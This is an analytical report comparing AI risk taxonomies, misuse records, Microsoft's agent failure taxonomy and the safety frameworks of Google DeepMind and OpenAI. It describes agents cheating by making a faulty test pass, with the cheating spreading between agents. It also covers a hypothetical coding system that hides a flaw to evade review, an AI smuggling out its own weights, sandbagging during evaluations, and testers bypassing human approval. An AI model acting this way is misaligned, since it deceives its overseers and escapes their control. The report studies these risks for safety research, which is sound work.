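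The group worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to match more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to the risks they address (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). A regulator could use the matches to look for risks that experts rate as severe but few rules cover.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The hospital assistant's developer, who has already listed forged letters, confused drug names and missing doubts, would quickly find more risks. For "unequal performance", the team might test the assistant with patients who have strong accents, and for "security vulnerabilities", they might check whether outsiders could get into the recordings. They would still have to work out a pathway for each risk, since the checklist does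 not include pathways.

There is little evidence that AI companies plan their research this way. Slattery and colleagues describe what developers, auditors and regulators could do with the repository, but they don't name a company that has used it to choose a project. Most of its visible users advise on AI or study its regulation. McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* summarises the December 2025 version for readers of the law firm Burges Salmon, which had also summarised earlier updates. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large company that buys AI, paid for the expert ranking and reviewed its design, which suggests that it wanted help deciding which risks to tackle first.

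## What recorded misuse and failures add to the lists

The MIT repository shows which harms people write about. Most evidence of what people and AI systems have actually done comes from three other sources. AI companies investigate suspicious customers and publish some of the cases as "threat intelligence". Public incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. Companies also employ red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do.

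Each source misses different things. Suppose clerks at several hospitals use the letter-writing assistant to forge opioid letters. The assistant's developer might notice the requests but wouldn't know whether any pharmacy dispensed the pills. A database would hold only the cases that reached the news, probably those that ended in a death or an arrest. A red team could show that forging a letter is easy, but not how many clerks do it. None of these sources could supply a reliable probability for an expected-harm calculation.

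### Misuse that a developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly training another model on Claude's answers).

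Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical misuse. It devotes 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud, but we can't infer from those page counts how common each one is.

One of the scams was a network of more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese studio advertised the apps as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones, who had to pay to keep talking once their allowance ran out. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude rarely refused. In a few conversations Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time would probably miss an operation like this.

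A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which took different political sides depending on who was paying. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the network's reach at the second-lowest of six levels. The influence operations with the widest real audiences were the ones that state media put on air. The amount of text an operation produces is therefore a poor guide to its harm.

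In the third and more worrying case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The service could get a file on any phone number without showing a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the system was already running on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban did not shut it down.

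Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) dealt mostly with cybercrime and fraud. Its main case was an extortion scheme that hit at least 17 organisations within a month, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-sponsored group that had AI carry out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026 it had found attackers of every type it investigated, including lone individuals, using AI this way.

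Conventional weapons were a new category, with six cases. In one, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic also published five biological cases and believes that no private company had shared such evidence before. It does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm, so these cases may not be misuse in the sense used here. New categories don't prove that misuse has spread to new fields, because a company that starts looking for weapons work will find some that it would previously have missed.

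Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would expand existing threats by making skilled labour cheaper, and the hacking cases support this prediction. None of the cases relied on an entirely new technique, but individuals ran campaigns that used to need a team. More automation did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Anthropic describes the uplift in these cases as greater speed, scale and depth. This is its investigators' judgement, because they couldn't observe the same attackers working without AI. Distillation is an awkward fit for a list of misuse because the immediate harm is to Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to object. However, the company also argues that its safeguards don't carry over to the copied model.

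### Simple abuses in the news

News reports cover many companies' products, so they can reveal misuse that a single developer would never see. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, analysed 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It separated cases in which people exploited what an AI system can do, such as imitating a voice, from attacks on the system itself, such as getting round its safety training.

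Nearly nine in ten cases were classed as exploitation. The table shows what people were trying to achieve, and it counts a case once for each tactic used.

| Goal | Tactics recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from content or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
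| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| Other or unclear | 27 | 10.8% |

Thirty of these tactics were attacks on AI systems, and researchers carried out 28 of them to expose weaknesses. The other two were a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures for AI training and a chatbot without the usual content restrictions. Outside research, people exploited AI systems' ordinary abilities 210 times and attacked a system twice.

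The two groups differ in what people did with the AI system, not in how skilled they were, so the 105 to 1 ratio isn't quite a ratio of simple abuses to sophisticated ones. An expert who used a chatbot to plan a break-in would count as exploiting an ordinary ability. But Marchal and colleagues did find that most cases needed very little technical expertise. They also warn that journalists prefer sensational stories and that companies may keep attacks on their systems private.

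Cyberattacks account for three tactics in this study and 37 pages of Anthropic's 2026 report. AI has become much better at hacking since early 2024, which probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic also chose its cases for novelty, and hacking victims often have reasons to keep quiet. About 70% of the links that Marchal and colleagues recorded between a tactic and a medium involved images, audio or video, whereas Anthropic would rarely see someone clone a voice or fake a nude photograph, because Claude mainly writes text and code.

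The Google study also found uses that broke no rules but still seemed wrong. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press the US Congress for gun control. TikTok users made dead or missing children appear to narrate what had happened to them. A list built around criminals and hostile states has no obvious place for these cases.

Some of the cases are hard to prevent by changing the model, because developers want their systems to produce realistic pictures and voices. Marchal and colleagues therefore suggest "prebunking", or teaching people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. They also want companies to pool anonymous records of misuse, as airlines do with safety data.

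### What 133 incidents can and can't change

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 incidents from the public AI Incident Database into nine types of threat, but its method and results sections conflict. According to the method section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and bias are the most common problems. The results section covers reports from May to November 2025 and lists misuse as the most common, with 81 incidents (61%), followed by unreliable outputs with 36 (27%) and supply chain problems with seven (5%). The other six types, including bias, account for the remaining nine incidents.

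The results section is the better guide because it gives counts, and because in the conclusion Huwyler also names misuse and unreliable outputs as the main problems. But the misuse category is broad and includes employees who use AI tools without their employer's approval, many of whom intend no harm.

Huwyler suggests the records contain few bias cases because companies rarely disclose them. Victims may also not notice the bias. For example, a patient whose accent leads to a worse letter has no way of knowing that other patients get better ones.

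Both accounts say that academic researchers focus too much on technical attacks on AI systems compared with what goes wrong in practice. Huwyler doesn't count research papers to support this, but the Google study's count of two real attacks supports it. The early research on attacks was still useful. By 2026 Anthropic had found criminals attacking other AI companies' systems to steal access to models, and researchers had demonstrated similar weaknesses when real attacks were still scarce.

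Incident counts are also a poor guide to catastrophes, because a small sample will usually contain none. If a share $q$ of all incidents are catastrophes, the chance that a random sample of $n$ incidents includes none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-q)^n$$

Suppose one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe that does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary incident. A sample of 133 incidents would have an 88% chance of containing no catastrophe, even though catastrophes would account for about 91% of the expected harm. Someone who set priorities from the sample alone would probably devote no effort to catastrophes.

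The counts of recorded incidents are a good reason to work harder on frequent harms such as scams and invented facts, which happen often enough for a team to measure whether a defence works. But a low count is a bad reason to move staff away from work on biological weapons, since it might mean that safeguards are working.

For rare disasters, the useful records are those of warning signs. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher planning risky experiments on a virus did all the work with the company's weakest models, because safeguards blocked such requests on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. The case suggests that the safeguards limited what the researcher could get, and that people doing such work want to use AI. It is of very little use in estimating the probability of an attack. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions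 it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Failures that Microsoft's testers found

Agents can fail in more ways than chatbots because they take actions, keep memories and work with other agents. In 2025 Microsoft's red team listed the ways agents could fail, using failure mode and effects analysis, the part-by-part method from the 1940s. The list drew on the team's own tests, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

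Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, set out 27 entries in four groups:

| | Safety (harm to users or society) | Security (loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| **New with agents** | 4 entries, such as an organisation losing knowledge because agents do the work | 6 entries, such as one agent impersonating another |
| **Known before, but more serious with agents** | 7 entries, such as misinterpreting instructions | 10 entries, such as false information planted in an agent's memory |

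Microsoft uses "failure mode" more broadly than is usual in this field, since many of the security entries need an attacker.

The red team then spent a year testing agents that were already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the seven entries the team added in June 2026. They include tampered add-ons, misleading content on a screen, and agents that accept another agent's false claim to authority. Microsoft wrote that the tests had confirmed some of its 2025 predictions and falsified others, but it didn't identify the false ones. Naming them would have helped other teams judge how far to trust such lists.

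Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, and it was already on the 2025 list. People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful result. This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which even careful programmers often approved agents' actions with little scrutiny.

Microsoft says that testers bypassed approval at "very high frequency" but gives no figure. Even an exact figure would measure only how often skilled testers succeed and wouldn't show how often criminals try. The choice of testers also affects which failures turn up. All seven additions concern ways to attack an agent, and none belongs with the 11 safety entries. Testers who spent a year attacking agents were unlikely to find a safety failure such as an organisation forgetting how to do its own work.

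### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking passes from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed each one's design, main measure and predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. About 80% of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

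Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents therefore had two honest options: hand in working code and let the bad test fail, or point out that the test was wrong. Any agent that made the test pass had cheated.

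Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table shows how this sentence and other agents' cheating affected the results.

| What changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
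|---|---|---|
| The sentence about acceptance, with no teammates' work to see | 6% | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, instead of only honest work | 4% | 94% |
| An accepted cheat seen on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, when a new agent got only the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

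Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably true. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat more often with that label than without it. The shared record also gives agents a working method for a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. In STPA terms, the automatic checker gives an unsafe command when it accepts a cheat, and the shared record passes that command on to the whole team.

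Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. In an experiment with unlabelled cheats, where agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Every agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

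The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. Vaid chose where the first cheater sat, but not which agents would cheat later, so something other than copying could have made neighbours behave alike.

The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

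In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't measure how often it starts in real workplaces. Tests of single agents would miss the spread, so Vaid recommends testing models where they can see other agents' graded work. Developers could also run hidden tests before marking work as accepted. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop agents from copying them.

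## Google DeepMind's plan for safety research on AGI

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is about AI systems that nobody has built yet, which records of misuse and experiments on today's agents can't cover. Shah and colleagues state their assumptions about future AI and decide which dangers to work on now and which to leave for later.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. The plan uses a level called "Exceptional AGI", meaning a system that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An assistant that wrote better letters than any doctor but could do nothing else would not qualify. The plan uses this level only as an illustration, because different dangers appear at different levels of ability.

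The plan covers only severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact line to society, but a fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it because human drivers cause such crashes regularly. They recommend iterative deployment for ordinary harms, much as OpenAI does, but severe harms have to be prevented in advance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation.

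### Four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort risks by what drives them.

| Area | Driver | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Refusals, monitoring, access for vetted users only, security against theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | A system gives answers that pass human checks, although it knows they are wrong | Better supervision in training, then monitoring and limited permissions in use |
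| Mistakes | The world is complicated | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | Testing, gradual release, automatic checks on the agent's actions |
| Structural risks | Incentives and culture among many actors | People gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI systems | New norms and institutions |

Sorting risks by driver puts together those that the same research could reduce. Many lists instead sort risks by domain, such as biology or cyber. Suppose an AI system damages a hospital's network. A criminal might have asked the system for ransomware, the system might have broken in by itself to get more computing power, or it might have deleted files that it wrongly took for duplicates. All three would be "cyber" risks, but vetting customers would stop only the criminal. Vetting would also help against a customer who wanted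 to make a pathogen, which a list by domain would put under biology.

The *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as one subject, but the plan divides it among three categories of risk. If a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, Shah and colleagues count that as misuse, because the remedies resemble those for keeping terrorists from using AI to develop weapons. They count a system escaping against everyone's wishes as misalignment, and a society slowly handing over its decisions to AI as a structural risk.

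The drawback is that a team can't tell from the goal "keep dangerous abilities from hostile users" which abilities are dangerous. Someone has to study specific fields, such as biology or hacking, to find out, and Google goes back to working by domain when it tests its models.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, because no one could have predicted the harm from the system or its training. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the system had joked anyway because raters used to reward jokes, the same joke would be misalignment. For it to count as misalignment, it is enough that researchers could in principle find the cause in the system's internal activity or training, even if the system can't explain it.

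This makes misalignment a very broad category. It includes a program that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority, which hardly fits the description "the AI is an adversary". The breadth has a purpose, since biased loan decisions and deliberate lies both call for research on supervision. A supervisor with all the information the system had could catch both in the same way.

In another case from the plan, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the person and the AI are both adversaries. Shah and colleagues accept that their areas of risk overlap. They would begin by combining the remedies for misuse and misalignment, and they leave remedies designed for such combined risks to later work.

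Combining the two sets of defences may not be enough. Refusal training is a main defence against misuse, but a model looking for an accomplice has no reason to refuse. A second AI model could watch the conversation, though the plan warns that a misaligned monitor might not report what it sees. Strict limits on who can copy the weights look more reliable because they don't depend on any model's cooperation.

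### Five assumptions about future AI

Each assumption in the plan supports a particular choice of research.

| Assumption | Research choice |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using current methods, which rely on learning from ever more data and computing power | Improve the signal that tells a model in training which outputs are good |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
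| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that developers could add at short notice |
| AI could speed up AI research | Have AI do more of the safety research too |
| Progress will be roughly continuous | Test safeguards on each new generation and plan only a few steps ahead |

Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep advancing through current methods, mostly because those methods have worked so far. They cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's is technically feasible by 2030. If progress stalled, much of their research would matter less, but there would also be less danger. A switch to a completely different method would be worse, because the danger would remain and they would have to rethink the plan.

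Google DeepMind doesn't expect AI progress to stop at human level, and chess illustrates why. In 2024 the best program had a rating of 3,643, compared with 2,882 for the best human player ever. That gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against that player. A person can't reliably judge such a program's moves, so the plan relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge AI work. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. For the hospital's letter-writing assistant, a second copy could tell the doctor that the draft leaves out a doubt about the diagnosis. Expert reviewers might manage without this help if AI stopped at human level.

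The researchers set aside slower work, such as mathematical theories of how agents behave, because of the short timeline. They still think such work deserves funding, and would deserve much more if powerful AI turned out to be decades away.

For the fourth assumption they use a model from economics. It imagines that AI systems do all the research on AI software, with a fixed stock of computers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta + 1}$$

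Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $c$ is the stock of computers and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen in reality, because research also needs experiments, which take time and computing power. With $\lambda = 0.83$, each doubling takes about 13% longer than the last.

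The evidence doesn't show which case applies. For computer chess, Erdil and co-authors estimated the ratio $\lambda / \beta$ at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. For four other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. This is weak evidence for runaway progress, but the plan's argument requires only that such progress be plausible, since people would have very little time to react if it happened.

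### If progress jumped

The continuity assumption allows for surprises if they are rare, not too large and limited to a narrow skill. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct on a task in one step. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in computing power.

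An error of 20 points could still matter a lot if a model was close to a dangerous level of ability. Developers therefore set their warning thresholds below that level, with a margin based on how much they expect a model to improve before the next test. If a model improved by more than the margin, it would pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

Shah and colleagues think that if a single new model went from the level of a 2025 chatbot to doing all human work, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. Safeguards that had worked on the previous model might fail on this one. Developers would have to prepare for abilities of almost any strength, which the researchers think would become impractical. An emergency effort afterwards might handle an occasional surprise, but not a series of them.

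A model's abilities can also jump after its release, when somebody finds a better way to use it. In one case, researchers raised models' scores on a hacking test up to 20-fold with methods that included letting the models use tools and reason step by step. If outsiders discover such a method, everyone with access to the model gets abilities that the developer never tested.

The plan puts off work on superintelligence, on AI systems that edit their own weights and on "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. Shah and colleagues thought goal drift was some way off, partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills on the spot. They cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as evidence. Models have since become much better at such puzzles, so goal drift may need attention sooner than they expected.

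### Why misuse and misalignment come first

Hostile people and misaligned systems can search a defence for gaps that an honest error would hit only by chance. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes control away from people to achieve it.

In Google DeepMind's example, a company rewards a coding system each time it accepts the system's code. The system learns to get its code accepted rather than to write good code. Once the developers trust the system and supervise it less, it adds a hidden flaw that lets it release code without review.

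This requires three things. The system must be able to plan, which the researchers consider very likely as AI improves. Its training must reward the wrong behaviour, which is already common. It must also turn that behaviour into a long-term goal, which they rate "very unlikely to plausible" because nobody had yet observed it. These ratings aren't precise enough to calculate expected harm, but they show which step most needs evidence.

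The plan gives much less space to mistakes. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and that better AI will make fewer errors. They see two main exceptions. Military rivals might use AI in dangerous situations despite the risk, and an AI scientist might invent something very harmful without realising it.

Leveson and Thomas would probably object that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, as in the A320 crash. The plan's definition excludes more of these accidents, because a mistake has to come from a short series of outputs. Harm that builds up over months across a company's own systems counts as a structural risk, which the plan also leaves out.

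The researchers exclude structural risks because each needs its own approach, often including institutions that no developer can create alone. They add that technical work still helps, because a regulator can require AI systems to follow a rule only if developers know how to make them comply.

Structural risks are a serious omission from the plan. When experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues assumed no extra safeguards, they rated races between developers as severe as any other risk on the list. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the plan, argued in 2019 that lists of accidents and misuse hide structural causes. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, and accept that safeguards at one company achieve little if attackers can switch to another company's model.

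This division of labour is reasonable for a technical team, but it is less convincing for groups of AI agents that all belong to one company. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied each other's cheating, and a company that runs all the agents can change what they see without waiting for a new institution.

### From the plan to the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is the company's procedure for managing severe risks from its most capable models. It covers misuse in the most detail and also covers some misalignment risks.

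Staff first identify risks by considering what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to. They also draw on internal lists of risks, the company's own experts and outside research. They then select the risks that could cause significant or severe harm, which has left four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research combined with misalignment. Google doesn't say which other risks it considered, so outsiders can't check what it dropped.

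For each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need. These abilities define a "critical capability level", Google's name for a capability threshold. Version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | No fixed level |
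| CBRN, critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its situation and avoid basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control | No fixed level |
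| AI research acceleration, critical | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation, critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND and cover protection against people stealing or tampering with a model's weights. Google added level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-funded groups that don't work for a state. It recommends no higher than level 2+ for CBRN because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. For research automation, it recommends level 4 because a thief with enough computing power could quickly use the model to build something much more dangerous.

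Google also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level. A model that reaches it may soon become capable of severe harm, so staff examine the model more closely and prepare safeguards. A tracked level instead marks a smaller harm that needs its own response.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they prompt action earlier. It also points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins. The stealth level is also vague, because Google doesn't say which tests would determine whether it "cannot rule out" a loss of control.

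When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before general release. For the two research levels, it also requires one before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. Google doesn't set a maximum probability of harm.

One factor Google may weigh in deciding whether to release a model is whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. Google's release decisions therefore involve the structural risk that the plan left out.

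### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Google has revised the framework several times. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation level and extended safety cases to large internal uses of models with advanced research abilities. Version 3.1 followed seven months later and was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026).

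At the end of that month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Limiting access is one of the remedies for misuse in the 2025 plan.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels. For CBRN, the assessment also considered whether the model had detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The GovAI commentary had suggested that Google report on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. The October report partly does this, with broad assessments of AI research and loss of control.

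Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, so the plan's assumption about acceleration may be coming true at Anthropic before Google. Google's result is hard to compare with a threshold because the company no longer gives a figure for "substantially" faster progress.

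*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in August that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for Google's public policy and government relations unit. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models or take them further from the technical work. Google doesn't say in the framework who can block a release, so outsiders can't tell whether these specialists have gained or lost influence.

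## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI publishes five tests that a risk has to pass before the company prepares safeguards against it. It also names several risks that didn't pass and explains what it will do about them. Google, by comparison, names the risks it tracks but not the ones it considered and dropped.

The tests appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for managing its models' most dangerous abilities. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no such tests. For that version, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it called its danger levels speculative.

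### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Research categories | None | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Harm to prevent | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
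| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The newer definition of harm is more exact about deaths and implies a dollar value for them. If "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, one death or grave injury counts as much as $100 million. The definition of catastrophe in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues implied $100,000 per death, a thousandth as much. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but its death toll would fall far below the survey's top level.

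A model reaches the High level when it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous. It reaches Critical when it could create an unprecedented way of causing such harm. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its work.

OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds between risk levels. Under the 2023 version, a model that enabled anyone to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat counted as Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the score. Under the 2025 version, a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats counts as High, so OpenAI can release it if the safeguards are good enough.

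Before the change, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That rule applied to the score after safeguards, so it was less strict than it sounds. OpenAI calculated the score by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses dangerous questions scores low on such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. Under the new version, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately, for example by having testers attack it.

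Fortune reported that some experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, focused on security. OpenAI's controls were mostly principles, such as giving staff no more access than they need, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows such principles.

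OpenAI is clearer than Google about who decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### Two risks and five tests

OpenAI says what it concluded about biological weapons and persuasion, but not how it answered each test. For the answers below, this report applies OpenAI's definitions to one example of a biological weapons risk and one of a persuasion risk.

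| Test | What it requires | A novice makes a known biological weapon with a model's help | A model writes propaganda that swings a national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the ability to severe harm | Pass: the model supplies expertise that the novice lacks | Weak pass: the result would have to lead to mass harm later |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Pass: OpenAI tests models on five stages, from the first idea to release | Doubtful: a test can show that a text changes readers' minds, but not that it changes an election |
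| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pass: an outbreak could kill thousands | Fail: a swung election does not in itself kill people or destroy wealth |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that person with the tools of 2021 | Pass: textbooks and search engines were not enough for a novice | Doubtful: such campaigns existed before 2021, though they cost more |
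| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly undo | Pass: a disease can spread before anyone can respond | Fail: opinions shift over months, and journalists, courts and later elections can respond |

The fixed 2021 date in the "net new" test is useful. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, every step could look small while the total help to an attacker kept growing. But each year the tools of 2021 become a poorer guide to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

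Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would slow a race among developers to weaken their safeguards, but wouldn't stop it.

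The last test excludes most structural risks. For example, people could probably still reverse a gradual handover of decisions to AI in its early years, so the handover would fail the test during the period when it was easiest to reverse.
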